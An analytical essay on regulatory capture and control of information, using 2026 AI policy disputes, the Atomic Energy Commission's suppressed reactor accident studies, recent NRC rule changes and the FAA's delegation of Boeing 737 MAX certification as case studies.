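# Regulatory capture and control of information in the oversight of AI

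## Regulatory capture and three kinds of control over information

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars in the United States developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, broadcasting and banks, and by 2026 investors and officials were applying it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the problem concerns information. An oversight body (any organisation that checks a technology or its makers, whether a state agency, an industry body or a private evaluator) usually has to get its information from the people it is checking, and it then knows things that the public does not. It can therefore be too weak, because the firms know more than it does, and it can also become too strong, because outsiders know less.

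### Who guards the guardians?

In *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), an episode of the technology investors' podcast All-In, David Sacks discussed a papal encyclical that called for regulation of AI companies. He shared the Pope's fear of concentrated power but thought government was the most likely culprit, and he opposed creating an agency that would approve AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He asked what would stop the guardians we entrust with protecting us from becoming the new threat, and quoted the Latin question *quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (who will guard the guardians?), which he traced to Socrates.

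Fair Observer's opinion piece *The End of the Negotiation* (2026) replied in July that Sacks had been the guardian himself. Until ten weeks before he posed the question, he had run AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House while keeping investments in both industries. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

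This rebuttal is incomplete. An official with a stake in the industry he steers is an example of what Sacks said he feared, so if anything the reply supports his premise. The reply is stronger on who counts as a guardian. Sacks mainly had officials in mind, whereas Fair Observer includes company founders whom no shareholder can dismiss, and it answers the Latin question by saying that the public has to do the guarding, however badly. The piece also accuses Sacks and his circle of seeing power only in the state, which is not quite fair, because he said on the same episode that he would use antitrust law very aggressively if one or two companies came to control AI.

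The question "Who will guard the guards?" comes from the sixth Satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, not from Socrates, though modern editors suspect that someone else inserted it. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife to prevent adultery, and the speaker objects that a clever wife will start with the guards. In a longer version, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards know the woman's secrets and keep quiet about them in exchange for sex with her. Their silence brings the joke surprisingly close to the modern problem of regulatory capture.

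Plato's *Republic* contains nearly the opposite thought. Socrates says that the guardians of the city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz (2007) traced this passage in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, and sided with neither the poet nor Glaucon. If every guard needs another guard, a society would need an infinite supply of them. But Hurwicz saw several ways to avoid this. Voters can act as the final guards and remove elected supervisors who tolerate corruption. Ambitious officials may expose a bribery ring to help their careers. Or the guards can form a circle, in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

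Sacks himself proposed a circle of this sort. He praised the American founders for dividing power so that the guardians would check one another, and he trusted competition to check AI companies in the same way. In May he counted five laboratories competing to build the most capable models. By September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced, he was calling Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, which would leave only two companies to check each other.

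All these solutions depend on someone discovering the misconduct, so a guard who sees only what the guarded person chooses to reveal is of little use. Voters cannot punish a supervisor for bribes they never hear of, and Hurwicz said his circle works on the condition that watching produces truthful behaviour.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the boldest statement of the theory in 1971: "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." On this view, the firms with the most at stake obtain the policies they want, typically to keep competitors out. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the literature distinguished a broad sense of capture, any process by which special interests influence what the state does, from a narrow sense, the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The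 broad sense covers nearly all successful lobbying, while the narrow sense fits AI awkwardly because several companies compete and many places have no dedicated agency to manipulate.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wanted a definition that evidence could bear on. For them capture happens when industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

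1. State a model of the public interest that is open to challenge and could turn out to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The demand for a stated public interest is harder to meet than it looks. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that meant Citibank was bound only by the rules of South Dakota. It had put its card business there because those rules were favourable. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

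The regulator's decision to spare banks the fee rules of fifty states looks like capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, plainly dislikes the outcome but does not think the charge is easy to prove. The decision might have made credit cheaper, and the regulator might simply have read the statute that way. The later financial crisis does not settle the matter either, because a sound policy can turn out badly. Kwak finds it much harder to excuse the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator of savings banks, for letting IndyMac Bancorp backdate a capital infusion so that it appeared better funded than it was, because the agency could be judged against its own rules, which it had failed to enforce.

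Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes a similar measure for general use, defining the public interest as what the legislature wrote into law. This is workable where a detailed statute exists, but it helps less where oversight is voluntary, as much of AI oversight has been.

### Why a happy industry proves little

Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, objected that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is bound to find some.

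Carpenter and Moss give an example from the regulation of cotton dust in American workplaces. Once the large firms had paid to comply with the standard, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may have been right, but rules also survive through inertia, since American institutions make any policy change difficult, or because the public likes them. A benefit to industry may also be a by-product of a rule that serves everyone.

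A prediction of capture can also be mistaken for evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Generations of scholars have cited the letter as proof of capture. As Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that one interested observer expected capture, not what the commission went on to do.

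Sacks's September post has the same gap. He told Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, that if they thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they should slow down on their own. Demanding their preferred rules first, he said, would reveal "another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall went further and called it a textbook case, but it doesn't meet the three-part test. Sacks was objecting to an approval process that the companies wanted, and policy had not yet shifted. Even the companies' critics disagree about their intent. The investor Bill Gurley said on All-In that he had first attributed Anthropic's warnings about AI to a capture strategy, then came to suspect that its people sincerely believe they are bringing a deity into the world. Sacks offered a charitable reading on the same show, in which Anthropic's staff think they care more about safety than anyone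 else does. This doesn't clear the companies, but the accusation is, for now, a prediction like Olney's.

The same standard applies to the charge against Sacks. Investments in an industry give an official a motive to favor it, but to show capture, Fair Observer would have to identify decisions that moved away from a stated public interest and connect them to something the industry did.

Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring evidence of intent may lead researchers to miss real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. They have doubts about the evidence even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct airline regulator that they consider the closest to a proven case. Another difficulty, which matters a good deal for AI, is that the best evidence of a firm's intent is usually in its own files, and a firm that keeps information from its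 regulator can keep it from historians too.

Finding that an agency is captured also doesn't settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Capture is weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it. The remedy for weak capture is repair, and they expect weak capture to be much more common than strong capture. In the closing chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators.

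### Four routes of influence

Money is the most familiar route to regulatory capture. Firms can bribe regulators outright, but an agency may also depend on the firms it supervises for its budget, and firms can fund legislators who then pressure the agency. The prospect of a job influences regulators more slowly. A regulator who hopes for a better-paid post in the industry has a reason not to offend it.

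Kwak's "cultural capture" requires neither. According to ProMarket's summary of his account, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. A bank supervisor may sincerely come to believe that what suits the banks also suits the country. The idea is plausible but very hard to test, as Kwak (2016) conceded to his critics in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because nobody keeps data on whose children go to school together and any regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it.

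The remaining route is information capture, a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010). American agencies must consider all submissions when they make rules. According to Kwak's summary of Wagner's argument, interest groups exploit this duty by flooding regulators with complex material, rather than withholding it, until they get a favourable result. An agency can also go wrong when it has very little information. The law professor Nicholas Bagley, whom Kwak also cites, describes an agency that acts in good faith but relies on the affected companies for its facts and lacks the means to scrutinise them.

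By Carpenter and Moss's definition, dependence of that kind becomes capture only when the firm uses what it knows to move policy. A regulator that cannot afford good engineers will know less than the manufacturer even if the manufacturer does nothing wrong. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party knows things that another needs to decide well. The distinction matters in practice because bans on gifts and revolving-door jobs do not help an agency that cannot understand the test results.

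### Three things called control of information

Arguments about AI oversight tend to use "control of information" for three different things.

One kind of control is the firm's control over information the regulator needs. Sacks, by then chair of the President's council of advisers on science and technology, wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya had suggested in May that an AI company might welcome this gap, and even press for an oversight body that understood less than the company did, because regulators who don't understand the technology are easy to dominate. He offered no evidence that any company had planned this, but the advantage he described exists whether or not anyone planned it.

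Another kind of control is the overseer's control over what others can learn. President Trump signed an order in 2026 for a voluntary framework under which companies share certain advanced models with the federal government before wider release, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Officials who examine these models before then may learn things that customers, rival companies and legislators cannot check. If officials choose what to pass on, and to whom, they have informational power, the ability to change others' decisions by controlling what they know. An incorruptible agency would have this power too, because capture affects only whose purposes the power serves.

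The third kind is control over what AI systems may tell people. Sacks's worry about an agency that gives "notes" to developers is about this kind of control. The problem could arise even if the regulator and the companies kept no secrets from each other or from anyone else. A company that trains a model and sets its rules already has a good deal of this control, even without government involvement.

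The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. A law that makes companies open their laboratories to a regulator reduces the firms' advantage, but it also gives the regulator more information to keep from everyone else. Publishing that information would reduce both the firms' advantage and the regulator's, but it might reveal trade secrets to competitors or a dangerous method to an attacker. Even if a developer published every test result, an official could still secretly tell it which subjects its model should avoid. The cases from atomic energy, aviation, intelligence and AI illustrate all three kinds of control, though seldom all three in the same case.

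## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter, regulator and keeper of secrets

For almost thirty years the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) knew more about nuclear reactors than Congress or the public did. It was also responsible for persuading companies to build them and for judging whether the plants were safe.

Congress created the commission in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe the arrangement as a government monopoly, in which the state owned all fissionable material and the plants that produced it. In *liminal 1946* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the secrecy rules, a late addition to the bill, to April 1946, when it was in committee. An American plan for international control, published shortly before, had relied on guarding materials rather than knowledge.

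The new category of "restricted data" covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Officials usually make a document secret by deciding that its release would do harm, but restricted data needed no such decision. According to Physics World, Wellerstein argues that the wording left room to treat such information as "born secret", whoever produced it and wherever they were. On that reading, a physicist with no security clearance who worked out a bomb design at home would be holding a state secret. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* notes that the 1954 Act strengthened the AEC's duty to review what it could safely publish, but the AEC still made that judgement itself.

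The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private business. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power, and American companies would not invest in reactors without access to the technical data. The Act gave them that access and let them own reactors. It also required the AEC to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards, in addition to its weapons work. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

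The conflict surfaced within two years. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody yet knew enough to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld their report. When one commissioner revealed its contents to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the AEC offered the Joint Committee a copy only if it kept the report confidential. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, and then voted three to one to grant the construction permit.

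Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisory committee a statutory basis, making its reports on licensing public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The Joint Committee's staff also considered splitting the AEC in two. The people who understood reactors worked for the AEC, which was promoting them, and the staff advised against a split mainly because they doubted that a separate regulator could find enough qualified people.

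### The accident studies

In the same year the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. WASH-740 described a catastrophe as extremely unlikely, but estimated that the worst one could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress added $500 million of government cover in the Price-Anderson Act, but the worst-case property damage was still more than twelve times the combined cover.

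In 1964 Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, asked almost in passing whether the AEC would update the study before Congress considered renewing the insurance law. A commissioner said yes. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the AEC gave the work to scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some AEC staff expected less alarming results, since engineers had learned a good deal about reactor safety in seven years, but reactors had also become larger. The scientists understood their task as studying the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible, so they assumed that every safety system failed and that the building around the reactor had a large hole in it.

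| | WASH-740 (1957) | Update (1964–65) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor size, in electrical megawatts | 100 to 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | up to 3,400 | up to 45,000 |
| Injuries | up to 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The injury figure for the update comes from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Walker adds that radioactivity could have spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and that Brookhaven soon decided to leave deaths and injuries out of its draft because the numbers were very uncertain and sure to cause an emotional reaction.

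The AEC hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would balance these consequences, and asked a consulting firm to estimate it. From 1,500 reactor-years of operating experience, the firm could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. The record was too short to support a much lower limit, because even if the true rate were one in 500, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the update, added that experts judged the odds to be perhaps as low as one in a billion. That figure was two million times lower than the firm's limit, and only opinion supported it.

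The AEC needed a frightening worst case to justify renewing the insurance law, because if the safety systems could be trusted, the industry hardly needed government cover. But it would also help opponents of nuclear power, and the AEC particularly feared the coal lobby. Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, recommended a brief statement that the study was incomplete and that the consequences appeared "somewhat greater". Commissioner John Palfrey objected that the AEC was already considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that the risk was too large for the manufacturers to bear. He thought hiding the study would make that look even worse.

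Palfrey lost. In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was now less likely but could have greater consequences. The letter, which Holifield had approved in draft, gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. Palfrey himself then told David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a Californian reactor, that no new report existed or was planned. The papers came out only in 1973, when critics obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

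This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most accusations do. The industry saw the findings before the public, asked the AEC to withhold them, and got what it wanted. It is much harder to say how far the industry caused this result, because the AEC's own reactor development division had objected to publication before Vann's committee saw the drafts, and the AEC had a legal duty to promote nuclear power. If the public interest is what the legislature wrote into law, as Carpenter suggests, the AEC could find support in its statute for both publishing and not publishing. Walker thinks that the suppression was probably inevitable and that it did not deprive engineers of any vital insight, but he also concludes that the commitment to development compromised the AEC's regulation.

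The civilian reactor programme was largely unclassified by then, so the AEC withheld the figures by leaving the report unfinished rather than by classifying them as restricted data.

### Experts against their own agency

The fuel in a power reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel will melt unless an emergency system refloods the core within a minute or so. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break as the original coolant.

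The result cast doubt on the computer programs that predicted real systems would work, and the AEC was relying on those programs to license plants. The result did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Walker reports in his short history that the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee while a task force wrote interim safety criteria. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter from the 1970s that Princeton later put online, notes that every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet those criteria.

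The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria. Its main researchers were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. After one local licensing board expressed serious doubts, the AEC called national hearings, which began in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out that AEC employees made up the hearing board. Sixty citizens' groups took part on one side, and the manufacturers and eighteen utilities also participated. The AEC would not let the groups subpoena anyone, but it released many internal memos after their lawyer threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

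The memos changed the hearings. Morris Rosen, the head of the AEC branch that assessed cooling systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned the task force, weeks before it finished, that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. Colmar told the hearing that the criteria were "a triumph of hope over reason". P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose fuel rod experiments the AEC had stopped funding, said that many colleagues shared his concerns and, when asked to prove it, read out twenty-eight names. The chairman of the task force admitted that a dissenting member understood the disputed point better than he did.

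Curtis Haire, who managed safety research at the Idaho station, testified that AEC headquarters had made his laboratory cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Haire thought headquarters wanted to avoid having to answer the public's questions. Milton Shaw, the headquarters official responsible, agreed that the cuts were censorship, if one wanted to use the word, and defended them as keeping speculation out of reports.

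Dissenters' careers suffered. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearings began, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his job in safety research after testifying, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a sheet of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

The secrecy had misled the AEC's own leaders too. According to the trade press, its chairman, James Schlesinger, was upset to learn how weak the evidence was after his staff had assured him that it was sound. Kendall argued that the AEC's experts knew enough but could not get anyone to listen. His advantage was that he could speak without risking his job. Disclosure laws and outsiders with some technical training exposed the weakness of the evidence, which a formal duty to inform Congress had failed to do.

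Their effect on policy was modest. The hearings filled 135 days and more than 22,000 pages. Before they ended, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with licensing seventeen new plants. The final rule, in December 1973, was slightly stricter than the interim one. Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic, whereas Walker considers them small but important. All the manufacturers except General Electric had asked for weaker criteria, which they did not get.

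### Splitting the commission

In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress gave the AEC's promotional and weapons work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split appealed to critics who wanted stricter regulation and had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. But President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, had asked for a separate agency because he hoped it would license reactors faster.

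The Act did resolve a real conflict of interest. Shaw had controlled both the development of an advanced "breeder" reactor, which he badly wanted to build, and research into the safety of ordinary reactors. From 1965 through 1968, the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million that Congress had provided for safety research. The AEC took the safety work away from Shaw in 1973, and the Act extended that separation to the whole organisation, so that officials who judged reactors no longer worked for an agency that needed the reactors to succeed.

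The split could do less to change who had access to information. A regulator with a single duty still needs data from the manufacturers. The rules on restricted data also survived, because the 1954 Act stayed in force. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. As Physics Today's *the conundrums of atomic secrecy* explains, Morland had no security clearance and no access to restricted data. The government eventually dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether a private citizen's own deductions can be born secret.

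Other critics think the separation went too far. A regulator responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but not for plants that never get built, so it has good reason to ask for another study. Developers have long complained about the NRC's structure and schedules, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Congress responded in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 by directing the NRC to be more efficient.

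The argument is serious, but separation can't be the whole explanation. Under the AEC, the average construction permit review had already grown from about a year in 1965 to more than eighteen months in 1970, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Walker attributes the delay to larger, less familiar reactors and to a workload that grew far faster than the staff.

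### The NRC in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. It set deadlines of eighteen months for decisions on new reactors and twelve for licence renewals, enforced by caps on the fees the NRC can recover. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the duty Congress removed in 1974.

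In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, without giving a cause. A year later the Supreme Court gave the president more power over independent agencies. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics feared he could use the ruling against the NRC. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, defended the agency's autonomy at an energy summit that June. According to Acharya (2026), he said "Independence does not mean isolation" and argued that rising demand for electricity required regulators to act faster.

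The NRC has been losing the people who would have to do this. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in sixteen months and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). Many who left were senior specialists. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) describes an internal proposal she saw to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, although the inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would stay. A staff member told her that NRC inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. Fewer inspections would make the agency more dependent on what operators report.

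Three rules from the autumn of 2026 also affect what the regulator and the public can learn:

- In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had authorised. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so a promoter's tests now help to support a licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports objections that some of the data could be classified, which would put it beyond public scrutiny. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.
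- A hearing rule published on 3 November abolished the file of documents that NRC staff had to disclose in contested cases. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it also wrote into the rules a common practice of excluding unpublished drafts and some internal communications. Papers of this sort had exposed the AEC's doubts in 1972. The NRC maintains that the rule preserves public participation, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports.
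- A rule published on 17 November would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards from February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections first. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee would lose its regular reviews of safety research and its right to a reply within 90 days when it proposes a new rule. In the 1960s this committee had warned that a melting core might break out of its containment, and it had pressed for realistic cooling tests. Its present chairman supports the change.

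### Whether a president can capture a regulator

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires the industry to do the steering, so pressure from a president is not enough. An elected president may sincerely believe that the country needs more reactors, and Congress had already asked for faster licensing. Two reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, backed the October rule, but their support doesn't show that they caused it. Establishing capture would require evidence that companies shaped the order and that the new rules give the public less protection than the law requires.

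Political control of a nuclear regulator may be about as dangerous as capture by industry. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that political influence on a nuclear regulator puts the whole country at risk. She cited Fukushima, where she said the meltdown followed years of collusion between the Japanese government and the plant's operator. A commissioner who can lose his job for displeasing the president has as much reason to be cautious as one who hopes for a job in the industry. The president's power to remove commissioners also makes capture easier, because a company needs to persuade only the White House.

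Voters can punish a president for bad regulation, which they could never do to the AEC's commissioners, but only if they learn of it before an accident. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC to explain why it had changed or removed each requirement, and why it planned to drop the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The letter also asked for formal objections that NRC staff had filed, the present-day counterpart of Rosen and Colmar's memo.

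## The Boeing 737 MAX and the delegation of safety checks to the manufacturer

In nuclear power, the regulator's own staff interpret what operators report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, lets the manufacturer's employees make many of these judgments. Under this practice, called delegation, a regulator hands official checks to the firm it is checking or to another private party. By November 2016, four months before it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification tasks to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

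### Why the FAA relies on Boeing's engineers

The FAA has delegated checks for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the usual reasons for delegation, which are that the agency has limited staff and that a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He could also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

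Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as representatives, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. That year it introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorised the company instead, and Boeing chose and managed its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. In 2019, an international panel found that the FAA office supervising them had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of whom were senior. The representatives communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of queries the specialists received. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

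The FAA meant to delegate routine work and review new or safety-critical designs itself, but it relied largely on Boeing to tell it which designs were new. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes a finding by the Department of Transportation's inspector general that the agency relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not identify the MAX's new flight-control software as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

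### How MCAS grew

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing had fitted larger engines to a design from the 1960s, and their size and position affected the aircraft's stability in certain conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It used readings from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

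Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. The following June, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to their minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives supposed to act for the FAA concurred.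 Boeing later told the House committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same minutes, they had agreed to use that name only internally.

Boeing had intended MCAS for an extreme flight condition. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds, within the range of normal flying, and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but it found that Boeing never repeated its failure analysis for the more powerful version.

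Some Boeing engineers saw the danger in MCAS. In 2015 a representative asked whether it was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly against the pilot. Boeing reviewed the matter, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody told the FAA about these concerns. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that even he did not know, when he approved the redesign, that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or what had happened in the simulator.

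According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now had a wider range, but the FAA representative who approved the changes said nobody had mentioned it. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski (2020) reported that Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the change. Boeing did mention it in briefings to other FAA staff, but played down its importance.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's controls. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew was flying the same aircraft when MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. They lost control, and all 189 people on board were killed.

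FAA engineers fully understood MCAS only after this crash. They questioned Boeing in January 2019 and drafted a report, which concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have understood how the system worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March, when a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. The managers never finished the report because they considered it "overtaken by events". The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

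### Capture, too few staff or concealment

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House committee called the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". The committee's Republicans dismissed the report as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In a statement published by AJOT, two leading Republicans argued that the FAA had followed its process and made decisions on assumptions that now needed to be revisited. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed in February 2021 that both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Following the process is a weak defence, because it let Boeing decide what the FAA looked at.

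The evidence of concealment is strong. At least four of Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second test and never reported it to the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents containing the result, and the committee accepted that no rule required it to. In January 2021, however, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, in 2022.

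The shortage of staff mattered too. The international panel found only two technical staff assigned to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. It also thought that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. More engineers might therefore have asked better questions, but someone would still have had to alert them to MCAS. The FAA's test pilots also had knowledge that didn't reach the people deciding on manuals and training.

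Capture is harder to establish for MCAS itself. Boeing's 2013 minutes state in writing that the firm intended to lighten its own regulation, which is evidence that investigators applying Carpenter and Moss's test rarely get. Congress found the minutes among some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. One could call this information capture, because Boeing influenced officials by framing the facts. But Carpenter and Moss require consistent or repeated steering, and the officials who approved the manual did not knowingly favour Boeing over passengers, because Boeing had misled them.

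The charge of regulatory capture fits some other decisions better. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The managers had heard the specialists' warnings, so they didn't act out of ignorance, though they may have sincerely disagreed on technical grounds. In an FAA survey completed in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

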